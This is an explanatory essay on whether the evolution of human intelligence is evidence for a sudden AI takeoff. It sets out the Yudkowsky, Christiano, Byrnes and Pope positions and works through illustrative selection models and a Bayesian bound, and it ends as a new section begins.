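# Does optimisation aim at general intelligence? The evolution analogy in arguments about AI takeoff

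## Optimisation targets, general intelligence and takeoff

The evolution analogy is a family of arguments that use the origin of human intelligence as evidence about artificial intelligence (AI), especially about how suddenly AI might exceed human abilities. Most of them start from the observation that humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about six or seven million years ago, but only the human lineage went on to build science and industry. People who forecast AI progress disagree about what, if anything, follows from this contrast.

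The date is less settled than the round figure suggests. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, put the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. The review *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists molecular estimates of five to seven million years, at least seven to eight million, and 10.6 million, the last based on mutation rates in non-human apes. Fossils favour the older dates. *Appropriate Assignment of Fossil Calibration Information Minimizes the Difference* treats *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, a species from Chad about seven million years old, as one of the earliest on the human line. If that is right, the two lineages had already split by then. The spread hardly matters for the argument about AI, because the separate history of humans takes up only some 2 or 3 per cent of the time since our line split from that of chickens.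 *Ancient evolutionary origins of epigenetic regulation associated with posttraumatic stress disorder* dates that split to about 324 million years ago, and our split from the rodent line to about 83 million years ago.

### Targets, by-products and proxies

An optimisation process is any process that repeatedly keeps the variants that score higher on some measure and drops the rest. Animal breeding is a familiar example. In the 1950s the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness, and in each generation his team bred from roughly the tamest 10 per cent, as *Human Social Evolution* recounts. Several generations later the foxes approached people willingly. They had also changed in ways nobody had selected for. They had floppy ears, curly tails, shorter snouts and altered coats, and they no longer mated strictly by season. *Evolution of the sheep coat* adds that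 their brains shrank.

The target of an optimisation process is the measure it actually uses to keep or discard variants. For the foxes, this was a score for tameness. A by-product is a trait that changes because it is linked to the target, although it is not itself selected for, like the foxes' ears and tails. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Belyaev wanted to reproduce domestication, which cannot be measured directly in a young fox, so his team scored behaviour, such as the fox's reaction to a gloved hand.

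The foxes also show how hard it can be to establish that a trait is a by-product. According to *Fear and Foxes*, the founders were farm animals with ancestors from Canada's fur trade, so some of the changes may have begun before the experiment. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* disputes that selection for tameness accounts for the traits that domestic animals share. The same problem arises with human intelligence, because the clear increase in general intelligence in our lineage does not by itself show whether intelligence was a target of selection or a by-product of something else.

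In natural selection, organisms vary, offspring inherit part of the variation, and variants that leave more descendants become more common. The target is fitness, an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations. The process has no foresight. A variant spreads because of what it does for its bearers now, so selection doesn't favour a change that would help only after ten further changes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Early humans gained nothing by sharing ideas if no one listened, or by listening if no one had ideas to share. Natural selection also acts mainly on individuals, so a trait that would make a whole population more inventive but reduce its carriers' own fitness will usually become less common.

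Participants in this debate often speak of what evolution was "trying" to do. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. The objection is fair, but the word "target" doesn't have to imply a goal, since it refers to the measure that determines which variants survive or disappear.

Most current AI systems come from a different optimisation process, gradient descent. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a big model has many billions of them. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the network assigned low probability to the word that came next in a text. The procedure works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly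 in the direction that lowers it. With parameters θ, loss L and a small step size η, each step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Over very many steps, this turns a network with random parameters into a working system.

Like natural selection, gradient descent has no foresight, since each step depends only on the slope at the current point. But it makes far more progress per step, because it computes a direction of improvement for every parameter at once, while natural selection acts on more or less random variants and retains the survivors. When gradient descent trains a model to predict the next word, that target is a proxy for what developers want, which is a useful system. There is a further optimisation process beyond training, in which developers compare designs, customers compare products, and the worse ones drop out. A claim about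 what "AI development" selects for can therefore be true of the training run and false of the market, or the other way round.

### General intelligence, speed and continuity

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones new to the learner. A chess program lacks this ability, however well it plays. Humans have a good deal of it and can learn to read circuit diagrams, for example, even though natural selection never acted on that skill. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with this ability, though definitions vary.

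Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI far beyond human ability, and the word can also mean the speed of that transition. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, separates takeoff speed from timelines, which are about how long it will be before advanced AI arrives. Someone can expect AGI in forty years and a takeoff of one week. The labels for speed are confusing because writers use them differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, reports the scale in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Other writers call a takeoff of a few years slow.

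Continuity is a separate matter from speed. Progress is discontinuous when it jumps far above what extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted, and a curve can be very steep without such a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for this case, referring to hyperbolic growth. In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes eight years, the next takes four, then two, then one, so after fifteen years the quantity is sixteen times as large, with no break in the curve. Both sides of the dispute about continuity can therefore expect very rapid change. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, remarks in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that even the best-known defender of continuous takeoff expects it to be much faster than it would be under any mainstream view.

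AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* tests for a discontinuity by measuring how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. If chess programs gain 50 rating points a year and a new program arrives 250 points above the best earlier one, the jump equals five years of progress. AI Impacts reports a real jump in chess ratings in 2007 that equalled slightly more than five years of earlier progress. The method needs an existing trend. When the first unit of a new product appears, the count goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by this measure, and AI Impacts treats such cases separately. The method also requires judgement about how to extend the old trend and which metric is worth tracking.

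In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) instead defined slow takeoff by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The same ratio applies at other scales, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Output must grow by about 19 per cent a year to double in four years; at 3 per cent a year, doubling takes around 23 years. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would therefore mean faster world growth than any on record. The hyperbolic curve described above also counts as slow.

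Kokotajlo used historical estimates of gross world product to check whether anything faster than "slow" has happened before. He looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years before 3000 BC, having never previously doubled within four thousand years, and it doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC with no sign of an earlier doubling within twenty-four thousand years. The older case roughly coincides with the start of agriculture, and the records for it are sparse. Nothing since 3000 BC qualifies, not even the industrial revolution, so a takeoff that failed Christiano's test would be very unusual in economic history.

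Critics quickly pointed out that the test might give no warning of a sudden advance in AI. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written discussion between the two, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could advance very suddenly, expects growth to stay near 5 per cent a year, with no warning in the figures, until an AI abruptly ends the world. He is happy to predict that no four-year doubling will come first, provided that an AI's conversion of the solar system counts as output. World output measures AI's effect on the economy, which depends on regulation and adoption as well as ability, so it could stay the same for some time after a large jump in ability. AI Impacts' measure can register such a jump if someone has picked the right metric beforehand.

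### The steps of the argument

With these terms in place, the argument from evolution to a sudden takeoff has a short skeleton:

1. Evolution produced a jump: in a short time, human capabilities rose far above the earlier trend among animals.
2. The development of AI resembles evolution in whatever respect brought about the jump.
3. So AI capabilities will probably jump too.

Critics of the evolution analogy attack different parts of it, and dividing it into levels helps to distinguish their objections. Byrnes starts with an AI that learns to play Pac-Man. What he calls the inner algorithm plays the game, taking in pixels and putting out moves. The outer algorithm is the learning procedure, which edits the inner algorithm so that it plays better. Human origins have the same two layers, since natural selection edited the brain through the genome, and the brain then does its own learning within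 a lifetime. A further level is the effects, or what the resulting minds go on to do in the world.

Writers apply this division to AI in more than one way. Many compare gradient descent to natural selection and the trained model to the brain. Byrnes prefers to compare the programmers' code to the human genome and the training run to a person's lifetime of learning, so the engineers correspond to evolution.

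| Level | Human origins | AI, with gradient descent as evolution | AI, with code as genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer algorithm | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers who design learning algorithms |
| Inner algorithm | The brain, learning within a lifetime | The trained model | The training run |
| Effects | Science, industry, population growth | What AI systems do in the world | What AI systems do in the world |

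The choice matters because engineers have some understanding of what they produce, which evolution lacked. Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm behind AGI, as they did today's well-known learning algorithms, and thinks a blind search is unlikely to find it.

One objection to the evolution analogy is that human achievements may have jumped without a similar jump in individual intelligence. AI Impacts writes of discontinuous progress in "returns, if not in intelligence itself". Human societies, with their power stations and universities, achieve vastly more than groups of chimpanzees do. But language lets humans pool what they know, so this difference doesn't establish how far apart the individual minds are. A critic may also grant that intelligence rose sharply but deny that it was ever evolution's target. In that case, human evolution is not an example of a jump in something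 that an optimisation process was steadily selecting for.

The analogy between evolution and AI development can also fail at the outer or inner level. It fails at the outer level if developers select for abilities that natural selection largely did not favour. A reply under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* grants that simple changes probably made our ancestors far better at accumulating culture, but leaves open whether human developers would miss such changes. The analogy fails at the inner level if human learners faced a constraint that AI systems never had, such as losing nearly everything they had learned when they died.

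The inference itself is also open to doubt. It rests on a single case, and a general likeness between evolution and AI development is not enough to support it. The two must be alike in the particular thing that caused the human jump. Rejecting the argument does not rule out a fast takeoff, however. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who rejects the analogy in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AI systems may come to do AI research or seek out their own training data.

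Three positions have shaped the debate. Yudkowsky holds that the gap between humans and their close relatives shows that small changes to a mind can bring large jumps in capability. This is known as the hominid variation argument. Christiano replies that the human jump reflects a late change in what evolution selected for, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness all along and should see steadier progress. Ngo named this the changing selection pressures argument. Pope attributes the jump to cumulative culture, in which each generation passes on what it knows and the next adds to it. In his view, this freed human learning from a bottleneck that he believes AI development does not have.

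## The view that human evolution shows a large jump is possible

*Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) presents an early version of the hominid variation argument as a conversation between two observers who have watched the universe up to the arrival of early humans but have never come across intelligence before. The Believer predicts that brains with language will design complex machines within centuries, although natural selection needs hundreds of thousands of years to build anything comparable. The Skeptic finds this absurd, because animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the sort, and the most impressive thing hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) have made so far is the handaxe.

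The Skeptic's best argument is that chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their genome with hominids, and most of the selection that shaped one brain also shaped the other. So chimpanzees should do about 95 per cent as well as hominids at whatever hominids can do with ideas. We know this prediction failed, but the Believer can only guess why it might fail. Perhaps small advantages in learning compound during childhood, or slightly better abstraction lets a mind solve problems much faster. Thinking might have a threshold, so that a brain missing one part achieves very little. Or hominids might have begun a long series of changes that chimpanzees had not.

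If a single missing part made the difference, an AI developer could add it and see a sudden leap, but if it took many changes, developers might have to find them one by one, and their systems could improve visibly along the way. In the comments, Yudkowsky accepted that the dialogue was only a surface analogy and proved nothing. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he wrote that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence, because the two lineages had been apart long enough for a good deal of complex change.

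### An inference about possible designs

By 2021 Yudkowsky was making a firmer claim. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, part of Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues about design space, the range of possible minds. Natural selection works by adding genes, he argues, and it could not add very many after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans gained abilities in a huge number of domains at once. Selection had shaped our ancestors' brains for jobs such as chipping flint, making water pouches and outwitting other people, and much the same brains later coped with the metallurgy, chemistry and physics of a nuclear power station. He infers that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain produces ability across a very wide range of unfamiliar problems. If design space contains such additions, AI developers may come across one too.

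This conclusion does not require that evolution selected for general intelligence. Someone who drills for water and strikes oil has still shown that there is oil in the ground. In fact, the argument depends on selection having had other targets. If selection had trained our ancestors separately in chemistry and metallurgy, we could not infer from the breadth of their abilities what one small change can do. This is why Christiano's reply, that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, does not persuade Yudkowsky.

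Human evolution is better evidence that a large jump in AI is possible than that one will happen. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of our brain technology but far less than 10 per cent of our effect on the world, so a nearly complete design need not have nearly the same impact. He also allows that a different technology might progress more smoothly, and thinks gradient descent already did so to some extent. In his view, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and MuZero, a program that learned to play games, covered wide areas by absorbing shallow patterns from a lot of data, but lacked the depth of a chimpanzee's intelligence. He argues that deeper designs are still possible and that someone may find one before the shallow kind has transformed the economy, but we can't tell from human evolution which will come first.

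### Returns on intelligence in the hominid record

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is the most detailed attempt to draw a stronger conclusion from human evolution than that a large jump is possible. Yudkowsky examines returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much ability a mind gains from extra hardware or better algorithms, and whether each gain takes more investment than the last. He treats hominid evolution as one such investment, with cumulative selection as the input and intelligence as the output.

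If every improvement had required ten times as much selection as the one before, progress should have slowed drastically. The fossil record shows no such slowdown. In Yudkowsky's example, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early small-brained hominid, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. These are just named points on the record, and nobody has shown that the two intervals contain equal amounts of cognitive improvement. Yudkowsky raises this objection himself and answers that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat anatomy all seem to show steady or mildly accelerating change.

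Another part of the case comes from the energy that brains use. The human brain takes about 20 per cent of the body's supply, which could otherwise support, for example, the immune system. Selection tends to shift energy between uses until an extra unit adds the same fitness in each. Suppose a mutation allows the brain to do the same work on 19 per cent. If further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, on Yudkowsky's figure. He concludes that better wiring made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as efficient bulbs can lead people to spend more on lighting. He also says that this reveals very little about how much intelligence a given increase in size adds.

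A steady record could still hide falling returns if selection on brains had become much stronger. Yudkowsky thinks it probably did become stronger, because the more hominids did with their brains, the more their competition with each other depended on brains. To limit how far returns could have fallen, he turns to two standard results from population genetics. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers fitness 1 + s, against an average of 1, in a population of N individuals. Then

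- its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s;
- if it does spread, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where ln is the natural logarithm.

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent fitness advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years at 25 years a generation. With an advantage of 0.03 per cent, the chance falls to 0.06 per cent and the spread takes over two million years. Improvements that weak would hardly ever accumulate. Since hominid brains did keep evolving, the typical successful mutation must have continued to bring a reasonable gain in fitness. This is the paper's lower bound, and it rules out a history in which the mental gap between chimpanzees and humans is small, selection was intense, and the fitness gain from each mutation fell steeply.

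However, the bound applies to fitness, and AI forecasters want to know about ability. Fitness can rise a lot when ability rises only a little. For example, if everyone prefers the mate who seems even slightly cleverer, a tiny gain in ability can bring many more descendants. Yudkowsky acknowledges this loophole, though he thinks the record shows diminishing returns only on a strained reading.

The same formulas help estimate how small the "small" change was, which the 2021 argument leaves open. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but when one is useful only in the presence of another, the earlier one must become common before selection favours the later one. If each step in such a chain needed 875 generations, fewer than 300 steps would fit into the 250,000 or so generations since the split. That is a short chain compared with the history that produced the chimpanzee brain, and it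 fits the anatomy, since human brains look more like enlarged chimpanzee brains than like a new organ. But a change that is small by the standards of evolution could still be a lot of work for an engineer. A chain of nearly 300 steps is far more than one missing part, and a great many independent changes could have spread alongside it. The 95 per cent similarity between the genomes does not settle the matter either, because 5 per cent of a genome of three billion letters is 150 million letters, even if most of them have no effect.

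Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is in tension with his later commentary. In 2013 he wrote that stronger selection should make us suspect that the huge gap between humans and chimpanzees came from a lot of optimisation with merely linear returns, rather than from a little optimisation that yielded a lot. In 2021 he said that a small enhancement was enough. The earlier argument did not need a jump, because he thought that even a steady curve would lead to a very fast takeoff once AI systems began improving themselves. An argument for a jump in ability before that point has to rely on the stronger claim of 2021.

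### From evolution's difficulties to engineers' difficulties

Even if we could measure evolution's curve well, AI research could follow a different one. Yudkowsky connects the two by arguing that engineers should find it easier to do whatever evolution can do, although evolution has a long head start. Engineers have foresight, which natural selection lacks. For instance, freely rotating wheels are efficient but very rare in living things, because a half-formed wheel is of little use to an animal.

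He then considers a forecast in which engineers take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. This would astonish him. Evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to us, and anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* mind would already have built most of the parts of a human one. He sees human intelligence as a small addition to a chimpanzee's.

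Engineers might find the early stages vastly easier than evolution did and the last stage only slightly easier, so that both take them equally long. Yudkowsky considers this improbable because it assumes a particular irregularity that no observation supports. He does mention one way it could happen. AI might match *Homo erectus* on most problems without resembling *Homo erectus*, just as chess programs beat people by methods that don't carry over to anything else. This exception has become more important since 2013. By his own account in 2021, gradient descent had found a different route into some cognitive domains, and a developer who hasn't reproduced the intelligence of a chimpanzee can't assume that only the small step from chimpanzee to human is left.

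### A simple core still to be discovered

Steven Byrnes rejects evolution as a model of how people will create AGI, but he draws a similar conclusion from the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet found. His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. He adds that the design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and that little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet without any change to this design, people invented farming, science and computers, and an ordinary person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice.

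Byrnes expects the core to come from a new kind of AI, and he thinks that large language models will never have it, however much developers extend them. He guesses that a human-level system of the new kind could be trained on something like a single gaming graphics card. He expects perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first results that look impressive and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in essentially every domain. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts millions of person-years into the same gap. On his view, ability would jump even if no AI ever improved itself, because so little research would separate an unimpressive system from a superintelligent one.

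Much of this rests on his belief that language models will not reach superintelligence first. He does not argue for that belief in the essay, and he estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance treat these models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. The evidence from the brain is also incomplete, because chimpanzees have a cortex with much the same layout and did not invent farming. A compact learning algorithm may well be necessary for what humans did, but something else must explain why one species with a cortex went so much further than the rest. If that other factor was size or language, finding the algorithm would not by itself cause a jump.

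### Rare jumps, shared knowledge and small parts

AI Impacts considered these arguments and was not convinced, although it regards the question as open. Its first reason is that technological advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare on measures that people care about, and it had verified only about five. Simplicity also does not seem to be enough to cause a large jump, since society has invented many simple things without one. AI Impacts would change its mind if someone showed that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

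Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare in highly profitable technologies. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points out that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and that the proof might still be short. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they do little to show that finding one usually transforms a field. The low base rate therefore remains a sensible starting estimate. The jump in human evolution is a reason to raise it, but how far depends on what that jump consisted of.

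If the jump in human evolution consisted mainly of larger brains, developers might expect outsized gains from more hardware. But AI Impacts argues that they would then already be using very large amounts of hardware well before AGI, and the gains would arrive gradually unless the opportunity appeared suddenly. To judge whether individual minds jumped when human achievements did, AI Impacts would want to know on which measures of cognitive ability a single human is radically superior to a single ape, and how much of our success this explains compared with the sharing of knowledge.

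Yudkowsky had taken up the point about sharing in 2013. He accepts that if people credit part of our success to writing or a large population, they can't also credit that part to the brain. But he thinks sharing and the brain depend on each other. He suggests that if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Nobody has data on this thought experiment, but it illustrates that shared knowledge is useless to a mind that can't grasp it.

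The emphasis on sharing raises another difficulty. If humans pulled ahead by crossing a threshold at which knowledge begins to accumulate, the gain may have been a one-off, and AI may have no similar gain to make. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be barely over this threshold, and that AI systems might copy entire skills from one another, whereas people rely on speech and writing. He admits that the first small amount of sharing could have brought most of the benefit, and that the raw growth record can't easily settle whether it did. But he finds it hard to believe that a species as young as ours has already passed every important threshold.

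*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson raised a different kind of doubt, about whether a few key insights are enough for a runaway lead. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, this team should have gained a runaway lead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need "thousands of small insights", most of which come from a large community of builders and users.

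Hanson was writing about tools, but his point also applies to minds. If intelligence is also an accumulation of many small parts, each new part should add a little, and no single discovery should produce a leap. He listed "lumpy design", where quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones, among the things that let one competitor get far ahead of the others. In effect, he and Yudkowsky disagree about how lumpy intelligence is. In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky objected to treating Engelbart's mouse as comparable to a larger prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning. Unlike a better tool, a better brain changes what its owner can think about. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that better brains come from a few large changes. Nor does the limit on how many dependent steps could fit into hominid evolution, since thousands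 of small independent improvements could have spread at the same time.

Another comment under the dialogue explains the size of the gap without appealing to lumpiness. Useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not acquire the improvements in hominid brains. Human inventions, by contrast, spread by imitation. Yudkowsky accepted the point in 2013, writing that hominids would not have pulled so far ahead if their improvements had kept passing to other primates. The lack of gene transfer explains why chimpanzees never caught up, but not why the hominid changes were so valuable. If AI developers can copy one another's methods, a small change that generalises very widely could make AI far more capable almost overnight without giving any single project a lasting lead.

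## The view that evolution was not aiming at intelligence

Paul Christiano accepts that humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees in a short time, and he would not be surprised if simple changes to a chimpanzee were enough to produce the gap. He disputes that this tells us much about AI. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that chimpanzees are bad at technology because selection hardly ever favoured them for being good at it. He concedes that if selection had mainly favoured technological aptitude for millions of years, the human jump would count against his view, because it would suggest that tripling an AI's computing power and making a few small adjustments could hugely increase what it can do.

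### What chimpanzees were selected for

Christiano, quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, writes that the task a chimpanzee faces is largely independent of the abilities that later gave humans their advantage, such as making tools, doing science and building up culture. The two overlap somewhat, or natural selection would never have produced humans, but so little that a simple change could make a chimpanzee much better at technology without giving it many more descendants. Selection would not have favoured such a change whenever it arose.

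Christiano thinks humans are still clearly better than chimpanzees at the tasks that selection did prepare chimpanzees for, but by a much less dramatic margin. He suggests comparing this margin with the differences between chimpanzees and gibbons, or between lemurs and squirrels. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it illustrates why he expects related species to differ moderately in abilities that selection favoured all along, and the enormous differences to appear in abilities that it mostly ignored.

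The value of a skill can also change. Accurate throwing is much more useful to an animal that walks upright on open ground than to one that lives in trees. When an animal's body or surroundings change, selection can quickly start to favour a skill that it did not favour before. Christiano expects nothing like this from AI projects. He grants that something similar often happens within a single run of gradient descent, but he says it does not happen across the whole field of machine learning.

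One could reply that evolution was selecting for fitness all along, and that the fittest species did take over the world. Christiano answers that selection has no foresight and acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge on to the next generation, even though intelligence was good for whole groups of humans.

Christiano generalises from this that an optimisation process changes things smoothly on the measure it uses, but other qualities can change very abruptly along the way. For example, the number of keys on a phone fell from over a dozen to a handful within a few years once touchscreens became good enough, though phone makers never set out to minimise it. AI developers will select for usefulness, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow fairly steadily. If general intelligence is very useful, he argues, developers will sacrifice speed or money to get it, so it will appear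 as early as possible, in a weak form (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). On this view, an AI at the chimpanzee stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. The argument assumes that developers select for usefulness, but they may instead select for proxies that diverge from it.

A reader of the essay raised a harder case than the chimpanzee, that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had a brain of roughly normal size but was vastly better at science than an average person. Christiano replied that his argument still applies, though less strongly, because selection on humans came closer to favouring technological ability than selection on chimpanzees did. The case is awkward for him because von Neumann and his neighbours had the same evolutionary history, so a late change in selection can't explain the difference between them. At most, it can explain why selection had left so much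 variation in scientific talent.

### A model with two traits

Christiano's rule is easier to assess with numbers. Biologists use the multivariate breeder's equation to work out how several traits change together under selection:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in the average value of each trait over one generation. The selection gradient β lists how much an individual's relative fitness rises with one more unit of each trait while the others stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. Its diagonal entries measure the heritable variation in each trait, and its other entries measure how much genes that raise one trait also tend to raise another. For foxes bred only for tameness, β is zero for floppy ears, but the ears will still change if the genes behind tameness also affect them.

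Take two traits, survival skill s and general ability a. The equation becomes

- Δs = 0.01 β(s) + 0.001 β(a)
- Δa = 0.001 β(s) + 0.01 β(a)

where the numbers in G are invented for the example. Both traits start at zero. For 1,000 steps, selection favours only survival skill, so β(s) is 1 and β(a) is 0. Survival skill rises by 0.01 a step and reaches 10. General ability rises as well, because some genes affect both, but only by 0.001 a step, so it reaches 1.

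Then the animals' way of life changes, and selection begins to favour general ability instead, so β(s) is now 0 and β(a) is 1. General ability rises by 0.01 a step and goes from 1 to 2 in 100 steps. The first unit took 1,000 steps, although general ability was no harder to improve then. If selection had favoured general ability from the start, it would have risen in a straight line and reached 2 in 200 steps. Christiano thinks AI developers are in this last position, selecting for general ability from the start.

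So far, usefulness in the model has risen steadily with general ability. Suppose instead that usefulness is zero until ability passes 1.5 and then jumps to a high value, as a flying machine might be useless until it can leave the ground. Developers who select for general ability reach 1.5 after about 150 steps, and usefulness then jumps even though ability has risen at a constant rate.

Developers who select for usefulness itself do even worse. Below an ability of 1.5, every variant scores zero, so β is zero and selection produces no improvement. They can pass the threshold only by luck or by selecting for something else that happens to raise ability.

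| How usefulness depends on ability | What selection favours | Steps until ability reaches 2 | How usefulness changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with it | Survival skill, then general ability after step 1,000 | 1,100 | Slowly, then ten times as fast |
| Rises in step with it | General ability throughout | 200 | Steadily |
| Zero below 1.5 | Survival skill, then general ability after step 1,000 | 1,100 | Jumps at about step 1,050 |
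| Zero below 1.5 | General ability throughout | 200 | Jumps at about step 150 |
| Zero below 1.5 | Usefulness itself | Never, without luck | Stays at zero |

Archaeologists mostly find evidence of what our ancestors achieved, and only from scattered dates. This record would show very little for a long time and then a great deal either if selection changed late or if ability became useful only past a threshold. We therefore can't tell from the record which of the two happened. To find out, we would need to know what selection favoured at each stage, or how usefulness depends on ability.

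The model also shows that aiming at usefulness makes progress smooth only if systems that are slightly better in some way are also slightly more useful, which Christiano's argument assumes. There is some reason to expect this of AI because, as Ngo notes, people can make up for what an AI system lacks, so it can be valuable without being good at every part of a job. A wild animal has to do everything for itself, so a threshold as harsh as the one in the model is more likely for animals than for AI.

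### How far the jump can shift a forecast

In a remark quoted by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano adds that the more plausible his story was to begin with, the less we can learn from the human jump about the nature of intelligence.

Say that intelligence has a cliff if usefulness leaps at some level of ability even when an optimisation process aims at it. Let p be the probability that Christiano's story is true, supposing there is no cliff. If the story is true, we would see a jump in human evolution anyway. So without a cliff, the probability of seeing a jump is at least p. With a cliff, it is at most 1. Bayes' rule says that the evidence multiplies the odds on a cliff by the ratio of these probabilities, so

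odds after seeing the jump ≤ odds before × 1/p.

Suppose someone gives a cliff a 20 per cent chance before considering human evolution, which is odds of 1 to 4, and sets p at 0.3. The jump can multiply the odds by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. That would bring them to 0.83 to 1, so the chance of a cliff rises to at most about 45 per cent. If a cliff would have produced a jump by now only half the time, the chance rises to about 29 per cent.

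The argument depends on the value of p. If p is 0.7, the ceiling is about 26 per cent, so the human jump hardly matters. If p is 0.03, the ceiling is about 89 per cent, and Christiano's remark gives a sceptic very little support. Yudkowsky objects to the argument here, saying that theories which explain away the few awkward facts we have often don't deserve a high prior probability.

That warning is fair, because everyone who now assigns a value to p already knows about the jump, and a story made to fit a known fact tends to look more likely than it was. But the story's main ingredients are ordinary features of natural selection that nobody invented for this debate. It is less certain that selection began to favour general intelligence late in our ancestry, and strongly enough to produce the jump, so a reasonable value for p has to come mostly from biology.

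The ceiling also applies only to the fact that a jump occurred. Yudkowsky relies more on the breadth of human abilities, which could raise the odds further if a cliff predicts it better than Christiano's story does. That isn't obvious, because Christiano also expects simple changes to make a chimpanzee better at many things at once.

### Does a jump reveal a cliff?

In *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, the forum writer tristanm argues that human evolution is still weak evidence for a sudden takeoff. He or she pictures design space as a landscape in which height is the quality of a design. Natural selection and gradient descent both cross it in small steps, each taking the nearby direction that most improves its score. If a search limited to small steps produced a rapid change in intelligence, tristanm argues, it must have crossed very steep ground. A search for the steepest improvement in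 intelligence should cross such ground more often than a search optimising for something else. Aiming at intelligence would then make jumps more likely, and developers who understood the landscape well enough to skip parts of it would see even bigger jumps.

He admits that in some landscapes, as Christiano's argument requires, a search aimed at intelligence would follow a smooth route while a search aimed at something else would meet a cliff. But he thinks we know too little to assume that intelligence has such a landscape.

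A reply under the post, apparently by Sammy Martin, another writer on takeoff speeds, challenges the history behind this argument. In Christiano's account, intelligence did not determine the direction of natural selection, even indirectly, until quite recently. Once selection began to favour general intelligence, progress could have been continuous, though fast by evolutionary standards. Martin concludes that we can learn little about AI from evolution either way. He notes that his view is close to that of tristanm, who also thinks the answer depends mostly on what we know about intelligence itself.

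The two-trait model has no cliff, but general ability still starts growing ten times faster at step 1,000, because the search changes direction. A fast stretch after a slow one is therefore not enough to show that there is a cliff, so tristanm's inference also depends on the claim that selection had favoured intelligence to a similar degree throughout. He is right that a search aimed at intelligence reaches a given level sooner. In the model it takes 200 steps rather than 1,100, but it progresses at an even pace.

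### Why other animals have so little culture

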